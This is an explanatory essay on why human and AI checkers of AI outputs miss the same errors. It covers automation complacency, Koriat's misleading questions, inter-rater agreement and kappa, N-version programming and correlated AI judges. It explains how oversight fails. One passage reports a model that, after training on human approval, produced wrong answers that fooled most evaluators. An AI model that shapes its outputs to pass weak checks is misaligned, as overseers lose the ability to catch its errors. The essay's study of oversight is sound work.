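As an AI system improves, the people checking it have fewer mistakes to find. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested how this affects the checkers. Participants decided whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified as the T, and the researchers set its accuracy between 50% and 95%.

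The analysis of the experiment that covered this whole range included 208 people. Their overall accuracy rose with the AI's. But when the AI had drawn a box around the wrong shape in an image without a T, people with the 95% accurate AI were significantly more likely to accept the mistake than people with the 50% accurate one, even though they only had to look inside the box to see the mistake.

The evidence is thin, however. Each participant with the most accurate AI saw only two errors of that type. In a follow-up with 587 people and an AI that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, the trend was in the same direction but not significant. When the AI failed to mark a T, people often missed it too, whatever the AI's accuracy, and did worse than people who had searched without AI. Rarity was therefore only part of the problem. Checking a box around a letter is also very different from checking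 a fluent paragraph.

### As AI makes fewer mistakes

Checking less is the right response to a better AI system, up to a point. With the times in *Counting the Bandages*, checking everything at an error rate of 1% would take 27 minutes and save an average of six. The danger is that people reduce their checking faster than the errors fall. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between taking more care over each project and completing more projects. A better AI improves the joint result if the workers judge its ability correctly, but if they overrate it, they can reduce their effort so much that a better AI makes the joint result worse.

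Some evidence suggests that people who overestimate an AI's accuracy miss more of its errors. In Matzen and colleagues' experiment, some participants used an AI that was right half of the time. Those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. The comparison was exploratory and these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so carelessness could have caused both the bad estimates and the missed errors.

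An error rate can also change without the checker noticing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI system that they believed to be 96% accurate. The system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero over four blocks of ten recordings. Afterwards, only six participants reported noticing a decline, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Anyone who had set their level of checking by the advertised figure would have assumed an error rate *p* of 4% when it was 100% in the last block.

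People can also rely on AI too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, but still overruled it too often.

Even when the error rate *p* falls and the checker stays equally good, total harm may rise because people produce more outputs when they are easy to produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives an example in which the volume triples while the error rate halves, so harmful approvals increase by half.

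Paying people to stay alert also gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every output that is correct after checking. Checking earns nothing extra when the AI was already right, so its expected reward is proportional to the error rate. If a bonus of $1 is just enough to keep someone checking when 10% of outputs are wrong, the employer needs $10 at 1% and $100 at 0.1%. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Planting errors avoids the problem in their model because the employer decides how often to plant them. Otherwise, a firm may rationally choose to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, as Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains.

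Skill may decline along with motivation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that automated checks can take away the practice through which people learned to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this and finds that the fewer mistakes an AI makes, the more cases people must work through themselves to keep their skill. In the model, radiologists must work through 92% of cases themselves if they learn only from the AI's failures, or 67% if checking a correct output teaches them half as much as a failure does. These modeled figures depend heavily on an assumption about learning that nobody has settled.

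### Settling for "good enough"

Lawyers don't estimate *p* and *d* before looking up a citation. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option, so they *satisfice*, which means they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Satisficing also has a philosophical defence. Working out the ideal amount of checking takes time, so a perfect optimiser would first have to work out how long to spend on that, and so on without end, unless they stopped at some point because things seemed good enough.

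*Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* (Ackerman, 2019) describes the falling target for confidence as "a satisfactory chance for success". This is a plausible description of how checkers decide to stop, but it doesn't fully justify stopping. Someone selling a house for at least $300,000 can see whether an offer is high enough, but a checker who wants a 95% chance that the output is correct can judge that chance only by their own confidence, which a fluent wrong answer can inflate.

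Satisficing works better for checkers if the standard is something they can observe. For example, a lawyer can stop after finding the quoted sentence in the judgment and confirming that it is the court's own view. Whether the quotation meets that standard doesn't depend on how sure the lawyer felt beforehand. This check would have exposed the invented precedents in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. It would not reveal that a higher court has since overruled the decision, even if the lawyer reread the judgment several times.

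## Shared heuristics: when different people make the same mistake

A law firm worried that one reviewer will miss certain errors can add a second reviewer. This works well if the two tend to miss different errors, but people often miss the same ones.

Suppose Maya and Tom, who have never met, each check an AI system's answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Both read a smooth explanation that leads to the wrong answer, 10 cents, and approve it. They used a *shared heuristic*, a rule of thumb that leads many checkers to the same wrong verdict on the same outputs. The rule may work well on nearly everything else they check.

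### Other ways to agree on a mistake

If Tom had approved the answer because he was tired and skipped a line, his error would be random. He could have made it on any output, and Maya would have no particular reason to make a mistake on the same one.

He might also have seen Maya's approval and added his own without looking. The Crown Prosecution Service's invented cases spread this way, when a second document repeated citations from the first. Or he might have worked out that the ball costs 5 cents but kept quiet and approved 10 under group pressure, because everyone else in the meeting had accepted it.

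Maya and Tom could also agree because they had the same false information. Two lawyers who consult a database that wrongly lists a decision as good law will both approve a brief that relies on that decision, even if they reason well.

Separating Maya and Tom would prevent copying and group pressure, and correcting the database would help the lawyers. Neither remedy would help with the bat-and-ball puzzle, because Maya and Tom each got it wrong while working alone, and the puzzle contains all the information they need.

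It can be hard to tell from a wrong answer alone whether it came from a shared heuristic or from false information. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia (it is Canberra). Some may have read this somewhere, while others may assume that a country's capital is the city they have heard most about.

### Answering an easier question

*Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) describes how people often deal with a difficult question by answering an easier, related one. Psychologists call this *attribute substitution*. The easier answer is usually an intuition, which *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) describes as a thought or preference that comes to mind quickly and with little reflection.

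In the bat-and-ball problem, the easier question is what remains of $1.10 after taking away $1. Ten cents is the correct answer to that question, which helps explain why it feels right.

Substitution can also spoil a check. Tom might test the answer by adding $1 for the bat to 10 cents for the ball, which gives the correct total of $1.10. His arithmetic is right, but he hasn't checked the difference between the prices. If Maya makes the same substitution, the wrong answer will pass her check too.

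Someone checking a research summary may ask whether a claim has citations instead of the harder question of whether the cited studies support it. Oliveira and colleagues found that people evaluating chatbots' answers tended to treat dense information and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. This is close to a shared heuristic for checking AI outputs, but the evaluators still disagreed about many answers, and one of them frequently noticed biases and inconsistencies.

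### Koriat's 105 questions

To study mistakes that most people make, Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), took questions that most people get wrong from earlier research and pretests, and mixed them with ordinary general-knowledge questions. He gave 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa 105 questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, the students chose an answer and stated their confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100%. After a short break, they answered all the questions again.

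Koriat then sorted the questions by how the students had answered. He counted an answer as the popular one if at least 28 of the 41 students chose it, because a majority that large was unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Most students right | No clear majority | Most students wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 35 | 57 | 13 |
| Average confidence | 77.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
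| Correlation between confidence and accuracy | +0.47 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

(Koriat's text gives the confidence and accuracy in the first column in the opposite order, but it describes the students as underconfident on these questions, and only the order shown here fits that.)

On the 13 misleading questions, students were overconfident by about 46 percentage points and tended to be surer of their wrong answers than their right ones. The correlation in the last row compares each student's right answers with their wrong ones, a pair at a time. It is the share of pairs in which the student was surer of the right answer, minus the share in which they were surer of the wrong one, ignoring ties. A correlation of −0.24 means that students were surer of the wrong answer in about 62% of pairs. On the questions most students got right, they were surer of the right answer in nearly three-quarters of pairs.

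This is worse than having no resolution. On questions like these 13, an employer who rechecked only low-confidence verdicts would tend to recheck a larger share of the right verdicts than of the wrong ones.

Koriat found the same reversal in the students who knew more (63.4% of all the questions right) and those who knew less (52.8%). These were all psychology students answering trivia questions, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about specialists working in their own field. In another of Koriat's experiments, one participant was completely sure that Canberra was Australia's capital because he had lived there.

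### A common pool of clues

Koriat's explanation is that people answer such questions by recalling a few clues and choosing the answer that most of them point to. The more consistently the clues point to one answer, the more confident people feel. People with similar experience draw from much the same pool of clues, so if most of the pool points to a wrong answer, most people will choose it.

Suppose 70% of the clues in the pool point to Sydney, and each person draws three clues and follows the majority. About 78% will choose Sydney. All three clues agree for 44% of those who choose Sydney, but for only 12.5% of those who choose Canberra. People who are wrong will therefore be more confident on average than people who are right, even though both groups use the same method. If 70% of the clues pointed to Canberra, the figures would be reversed and confidence would be a good guide.

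Two people can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Maya might name Sydney as Australia's capital because she thinks of the Opera House, and Tom because he thinks of the Olympics. Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), emphasises that people draw on a shared pool of clues but don't necessarily draw the same ones. A manager who asked them for their reasons might therefore mistake their answers for two separate pieces of evidence.

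One way people could sense that their clues agree is by how quickly they reach an answer. In the 2008 experiment, students were more confident in answers they chose quickly, on all three groups of questions. Right answers came faster than wrong ones where most students were right, but wrong answers came faster on the misleading questions. The students apparently assumed that an answer that came easily was probably correct, whether or not that rule worked for the question.

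When students answered the questions a second time, they repeated popular answers 86.4% of the time and unpopular ones 77.1% of the time. On the misleading questions, they were more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one. Asking a checker to look again may therefore be more likely to change a correct minority verdict than a popular mistake.

These results fit the idea of a common pool but don't prove it, because nobody observed which clues the students drew. Speed and repetition were also only weakly related in the first round, so they may affect confidence separately. The model is also incomplete. Koriat compared misleading questions with ordinary ones on which a similar share of students had agreed. Students were more confident in popular answers than in unpopular ones, by 15.8 percentage points on the ordinary questions but only 4.8 on the misleading ones. Knowing the answer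 seems to raise confidence beyond what agreement among clues can explain.

### Following the more confident person

When two checkers disagree, they might let the more confident one decide. Koriat tested this approach in 2015 with two groups of 40 pairs of students. One group judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and the other judged statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". (Lima is slightly further east, although most people picture South America directly below North America.) Each student answered alone and stated their confidence, then each pair discussed the question and agreed on an answer.

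Koriat also calculated how often the pairs would have been right if they had taken the more confident partner's first answer. The table averages the results of both experiments.

| Whose answer counts | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| An average individual's | 80.7% | 33.8% |
| The more confident partner's | 84.0% | 30.8% |
| The less confident partner's | 77.4% | 36.8% |
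| The pair's, after discussion | 87.5% | 24.6% |

Following the more confident person had only a small effect, raising accuracy by about three points on ordinary questions and lowering it by three on misleading ones. In Koriat's earlier simulations, which matched partners for overall accuracy, following the more confident partner gave better results than the better partner alone on ordinary questions and worse results than the worse partner alone on misleading ones.

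Discussion moved accuracy further in the same directions and made people more confident in their mistakes. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading question about lines, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. In the geography experiment, it rose from 80% to 84%. When the geography students later answered the misleading questions alone again, their accuracy had fallen from 34% to 26%. Copying or group pressure may explain part of the damage from discussion, but neither can explain the result calculated from the students' first answers, which they gave before talking to each other.

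Discussion can work better when someone can prove the answer. Koriat cites research in which groups solving reasoning problems tended to adopt a correct answer once a member had it, even if that member was less confident than the others. Tom could show Maya that a $1.10 bat and a 10-cent ball cost $1.20 together. The students comparing lines had nothing to measure them with, and those judging the position of Lima had no map. Checkers who open the cited source are in a better position than either group.

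### A season of losing bets

In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) followed American football fans who wagered more than $20,000 on NFL games over a season. Students in a laboratory have little reason to correct their mistakes, but bettors can lose money if they don't correct theirs.

The fans bet against a *point spread*, the number of points by which the stronger team must win for a bet on it to pay. In one game, the New England Patriots were favoured by 6.5 points over the Pittsburgh Steelers. A bet on the Patriots won if they beat the Steelers by seven or more, and a bet on the Steelers won otherwise. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that each bet has an even chance of winning. Simmons and colleagues used spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was usually the better bet.

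The crowd still picked the favourite 89% of the time, according to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a press release about the study. Fans who knew that the researchers had increased the spreads picked the favourite 83% of the time. The bias also grew during the season, although the fans could see how each game had ended. Simmons and colleagues say that this fits the way people explain success and failure. A bettor who takes credit for wins and blames losses on bad luck will keep trusting the same intuition.

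In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains the bias as a form of substitution. Bettors at first ignore the spread and answer the simpler question of who will win. That is probably the favourite, and people rarely abandon their first impression. All of Simmons's colleagues at the Wharton business school who entered a prediction contest also picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

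Misunderstanding point spreads can't be the whole explanation. Walker and colleagues admitted only people who correctly answered two questions about how spreads work. The 248 who passed predicted the results of basketball games between unnamed teams, using statistics about how the teams had played. They chose the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time, and most of them chose it in 34 of the 44 games. In games where people named the likely winner faster, they were more confident in that prediction, as in Koriat's experiment. They were also more likely to back the favourite against the spread in those games.

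Favourites beat the spread in 26 of those 44 games, so backing them was right more often than not. But people were no more likely to back the favourites that beat the spread than the ones that didn't.

When Simmons and colleagues instead had fans estimate the difference in points between the teams, the crowd's predictions no longer leaned towards the favourites. Fans couldn't answer this question just by naming the likely winner, so they had to think about the margin. The result also suggests that false information about the teams was not the main problem, since it should have distorted these estimates too. Many people in an unbiased crowd can still guess badly, but their mistakes don't all lean the same way.

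*Elephants Weigh More Than…Elephants* (Simmons, 2012) extends the argument to other decisions about whether a number is too high or too low, such as a price or the value of an investment. A checker deciding whether a figure in an AI-written report is too high faces a similar choice. But none of these experiments involved AI outputs, and many outputs contain no number to estimate.

### Are misleading questions rare?

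Koriat looked for questions that mislead people, and Simmons and colleagues adjusted the spreads to make the intuitive bet a bad one. As with overconfidence, choosing questions this way can make people look worse than they are. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer argue that people learn their rules of thumb from the world around them, and that these rules should mostly work on questions that fairly represent it.

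In *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), Koriat accepts that misleading questions are relatively rare, and that confidence is usually a useful guide because most popular answers are correct. The paper reports that people were right 79.5% of the time when they judged which of two randomly chosen European countries had more inhabitants, and 78.2% of the time when they judged which was larger. Other researchers' random samples gave accuracy between 72% and 76%.

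Koriat found misleading questions in three studies without trying to include them. He asked people to predict which of two options most others would choose, on matters of taste, belief or attitude. Most people were wrong on 10 of 60 questions in one study, 4 of 60 in another and 4 of 50 in the third. Some of these may have been hard questions that just over half of the participants got wrong by chance, since he counted any question that a majority got wrong. Even so, in all three studies people were more confident in their wrong answers to these questions than in their right ones.

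Koriat found the same reversal in all 16 experiments he reviewed, five of them by other researchers. In one experiment on memory for sentences, people who had read "The hungry python caught the mouse" tended to believe they had read that it "ate the mouse". Someone who checks an AI system's paraphrase from memory could miss a similar change, because the altered sentence is what most readers would expect.

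### Are AI errors an ordinary sample?

The reassuring results come from questions researchers drew at random. An AI output usually reaches a checker after the developer has trained the model, and sometimes after another AI model has filtered its answers. Both steps affect which errors remain.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, 10 of which are misleading in Koriat's sense. An automated filter catches 80% of the ordinary errors but only 25% of the misleading ones, and each further filter catches the same percentage of each type that remains.

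| Filters passed | Ordinary errors left | Misleading errors left | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 7.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 85% |

The filters are worth having because they reduce the total from 100 errors to about five. But most of those five are errors that people tend to accept, and experience with ordinary errors would be a poor guide to them.

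This calculation depends on the filter and the human checker having similar blind spots. AI models share blind spots. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that highly accurate AI judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even when they came from different companies. An error that gets past one AI filter may therefore get past the next.

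Neither study tested whether the same errors also fool people. Models learn from human writing, so people could plausibly fall for some of the same wrong answers. But a filter whose weaknesses differ from people's would help a great deal, because it could remove errors that people miss. Today's AI systems may also make few of the mistakes that people find most tempting. An AI system whose training data includes the bat-and-ball problem many times will probably answer 5 cents, while its remaining errors may be on problems where people have no intuition.

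Training on human approval could also make misleading errors more common, as expected from the selection argument. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators rejected most of the model's wrong answers about long passages before training but accepted about two-thirds of them afterwards. The typical wrong answer now fooled most evaluators, as Koriat's misleading questions fool most people, although the average doesn't show that every wrong answer did. The flaws in the question-answering setup make it hard to say how far this result applies to other models.

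If AI errors resemble Koriat's misleading questions, checkers are unlikely to notice. In 2015, he reported that, in research still under way, people could not pick out the misleading questions even after being warned that, on some questions, most people choose the wrong answer.

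## What agreement between checkers shows, and what it cannot show

Checkers usually can't tell which outputs are misleading them, so anyone relying on their verdicts needs some other sign of quality. A common one is *inter-rater agreement*, how often people who check the same outputs separately give the same verdict. It is easy to measure because nobody has to establish which verdicts are correct. For the same reason, agreement can be very high even when checkers miss most of the errors.

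### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose Maya and Tom each check the same 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 14 | 78 | 92 |
| Only Maya accepts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Tom accepts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both reject | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Two checkers review the same 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 98, so their *percentage agreement* is 98%. But each of them accepts 93 of the outputs, so they would have agreed on about 87 even if each had chosen those 93 at random.

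*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which two checkers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when checkers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. For Maya and Tom, *p*ₑ is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.85. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) mentions 0.60 as a usual standard for strong agreement, and Maya and Tom easily meet it.

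Yet Maya and Tom each accept 15 of the 20 wrong outputs. If their firm relied on Maya alone, 15 of the 93 outputs it released would be wrong, a residual error rate of 16.1%. If it also paid Tom to check and released only the outputs both accept, it would stop one more error, leaving 14 wrong outputs out of 92, or 15.2%.

Now suppose the only wrong outputs were the six that Maya and Tom both rejected and the two on which they split. Each would have caught seven of the eight errors without rejecting anything correct. Kappa would still be 0.85, because it is calculated only from their verdicts, which have not changed.

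A low kappa can also mislead. If, of 100 outputs, two checkers both accept 95, both reject one and each reject two that the other accepts, they agree 96% of the time but have a kappa of only 0.31. When nearly every verdict is "accept", chance agreement is already about 94%, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports low kappas for this reason among experts who agreed 92.6% of the time. Kappa can therefore fall as an AI system makes fewer errors, even if its checkers stay just as good.

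### The independence premise

People who take agreement between checkers as a sign of correctness usually assume that each checker is right most of the time and that the checkers' mistakes are independent. If so, two checkers will seldom be wrong about the same output, so when they agree, they are probably both right.

The premise that fails here is independence. Maya and Tom each judge 83 of the 100 outputs correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both misjudge roughly three outputs (0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9%). Instead, they both misjudge 16, including two correct outputs that both reject. Someone who assumed independence would expect 4% of the verdicts they agree on to be wrong, but 16% are wrong.

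Most of this overlap arises because both checkers are far worse on wrong outputs than on correct ones. Even if each missed 75% of the errors independently of the other, both would miss about 11 of the 20 errors. The rest arises because they tend to miss the same errors and reject the same correct outputs.

More checkers would not necessarily help. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote improves on individuals only if each voter does better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. Neither condition held on Koriat's misleading questions, because most people chose the same wrong answer.

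### Why people who never talk miss the same errors

Software engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. In *N-version programming*, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and the computer follows the majority result. Engineers hoped that one program's faults would rarely coincide with another's. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

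*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically why faults in separately written programs coincide more often than independence predicts. The model describes programs that fail on certain inputs, but it applies equally well to checkers who miss certain errors.

Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses a particular error. It is low for an obvious error and high for a subtle one. Two randomly chosen checkers working separately both miss that error with probability *θ*². The average of *θ*² over all errors is the overall chance that two checkers both miss the same error.

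The variance of *θ*, a measure of how much it differs between errors, is the average of *θ*² minus the square of the average *θ*. Rearranging gives

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate.

If checkers missed errors independently, only the first term would remain. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

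For example, suppose each checker misses half of the errors 5% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. The average miss rate is 40%, so if misses were independent, two checkers would both miss 16% of the errors. They actually both miss about 28%, because the variance in miss rates across errors (0.35², or about 12%) is added to the 16%. If one checker has missed an error, the chance that the other has missed it too is 71%, not 40%.

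This can happen just because some errors are harder to spot than others, even if Maya and Tom don't copy each other, attend the same course or use the same rule of thumb.

The table extends the example to more checkers. A firm can reject an output if any checker objects, or it can follow the majority. Under the first rule, an error survives only if every checker misses it.

| Checkers | Everyone misses, if independent | Everyone misses, in fact | Majority misses, if independent | Majority misses, in fact |
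|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 35.2% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 31.7% | 44.9% |

Under a majority vote, adding checkers makes matters worse. Voting almost eliminates the misses on easy errors, but it raises the miss rate on hard errors from 75% with one checker to 84% with three and 90% with five. With a very large panel, the majority would miss half of all errors. Eckhardt and Lee proved that majority voting does at least as well as a single program, on average, if there is no input that more than half of the programmers get wrong. That condition does not hold for the hard errors in this example.

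Voting can still be worthwhile when it reduces failures far less than it would if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a typical program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and a vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold. With independent failures, the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold.

Their result describes the average over pairs drawn at random from one population. A particular pair can do better than independence predicts if each person catches what the other misses. A lawyer who knows the case law and a librarian who looks up every citation might be such a pair, but a high kappa between them would not be evidence of it.

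### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students knew why they had to work separately, and the instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other.

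Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more, comparing the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on all of those tests. If those two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share less than one failure.

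Some students made the same mistakes in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others made.

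About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Alternatively, testing may have removed the unusual faults and left the common ones, much as an automated filter can leave AI errors that people tend to accept.

Programs that share a misunderstanding can still fail on different tests. The cosine mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times.

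Knight and Leveson tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they caution that the result may not extend to other programs. They concluded that calculations assuming independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method is useless. After supporters of the method attacked their work, they repeated in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only statistical independence.

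In two experiments, researchers treated a result as correct whenever two programs agreed on it. They could not have detected cases where both programs gave the same wrong answer, however many tests they ran. A firm that counts an AI output as correct because two reviewers approved it will likewise miss any error that both reviewers missed.

### People who judge AI outputs

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts correlated 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If correctness were the only thing linking their verdicts, the correlation between two evaluators would be the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual figure is much higher, so something else must also have linked their verdicts.

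The evaluators may have agreed because they relied on the same simple tests. Their verdicts correlated more with whether an output passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. The researchers had rewarded passing those two tests in training. But the evaluators had similar backgrounds, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines human judgments of whether AI agents completed tasks on websites. In one existing dataset, annotators had agreed 89.3% of the time. An expert reviewed 30 of the runs they had labelled successful and judged eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, and the expert applied the research team's own guidelines,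 so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard.

Rosset and colleagues also had at least two annotators judge each of 106 new tasks, first alone and then after reading an AI verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. One agent, asked to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, had set all the filters correctly but overlooked a cheaper car in the results. An annotator who had at first trusted the method wrote that they had become wary of "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

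The annotators' agreement with each other had shown little sign of this. They disagreed on 22 of the 106 tasks before reading the AI's reasons and on 18 afterwards, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa probably fell because "failure" had become the usual verdict, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Some annotators may have deferred to the AI, so some of the changes may not have been corrections, but the annotators' examples describe errors they could confirm on the screen.

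Three checkers can also pass the same flawed item. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used to test AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts had independently reviewed each problem to screen out faulty ones. The research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, largely because of those reviews.

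OpenAI later audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, for instance for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 2026, OpenAI knew which problems a strong model kept failing, a clue the first reviewers lacked. The first reviewers may therefore have missed the flaws because they all lacked this information, rather than because they shared a misleading rule of thumb.

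Sometimes checkers who agree with each other are right. In *VerityGate* (Gupta, 2026), three people checked whether AI-written statements about credit cards used only the names and numbers in the evidence supplied. They agreed with each other 74% of the time on average, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.70. But their majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.02 with a program meant to make the same check. On four of the 25 statements, all three people accepted what the program rejected, mostly because the program treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. The people shared a sensible standard rather than an error, and the program was a poor source of ground truth.

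### Counting AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges of other models' outputs, and often ask several to vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates how much independent evidence such votes contain. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 counted as about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, a thousand judges would count as fewer than five, because the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1 divided by the average correlation. Three leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4.

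Treating every vote as independent makes weak evidence look strong. When the researchers did this, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference between two AI systems that a test allowing for shared votes did not find. A panel with a higher effective number can still be less accurate. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

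*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even different kinds of AI judge agreed more with each other than with human labels. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but could not separate their effects. How closely AI judges agree with people also depends on what the judges are rating. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges rating the quality of answers to questions about culture agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective scales, the figures were 58% and 66%.

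### What agreement can tell us

Agreement is still useful evidence. Maya and Tom could not agree on 98% of outputs if either of them often made random mistakes. Their agreement shows that they consistently apply much the same standard, which is reasonable to want from checkers before asking whether the standard is any good.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when one person accepts an output and another rejects it, one of them must be wrong. If two checkers disagree on 10% of outputs, their average error rate must be at least 5%. The true rate can be much higher. Maya and Tom disagree on 2% of outputs, so their average error rate must be at least 1%, but it is actually 17%.

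Agreement between checkers can be a good guide when shared errors are rare. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an AI system checked a cybersecurity test's tasks for inconsistencies twice, and the two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. People who could not see the AI's labels then reviewed 90 of these tasks, and their review changed only two labels. The reviewers could also have made mistakes, but they were at least a different kind of checker from the AI.

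Agreement is also better evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has models answer reasoning problems and takes the most common answer. If the models' errors are not strongly correlated, the wrong answers scatter while the right ones match, so agreement is good evidence. But when people can only accept or reject an output, any two who are wrong about it must have given the same verdict. Two accountants who separately calculate a total of 4,317 therefore provide better evidence that it is correct than two who each tick a box beside it.

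Many teams use disagreement between checkers to decide which outputs to review again. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) supports this practice, because people disagreed more often about answers on which AI judges also disagreed. The AI judges agreed well with people (kappas of 0.79 to 0.81). But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and they jointly accepted 9% of the answers from one leading model that people had rejected, which a review of the judges' disagreements would have missed.

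If half of all checkers miss an error, two checkers will disagree about it 50% of the time. If 98% miss it, they will disagree only 4% of the time, the same rate as for an error that only 2% miss. Reviewing disagreements is therefore a good way to find errors of moderate difficulty, but not those that fool nearly everyone. Even if a manager settled both of Maya and Tom's disagreements correctly, 14 wrong outputs would still go out.

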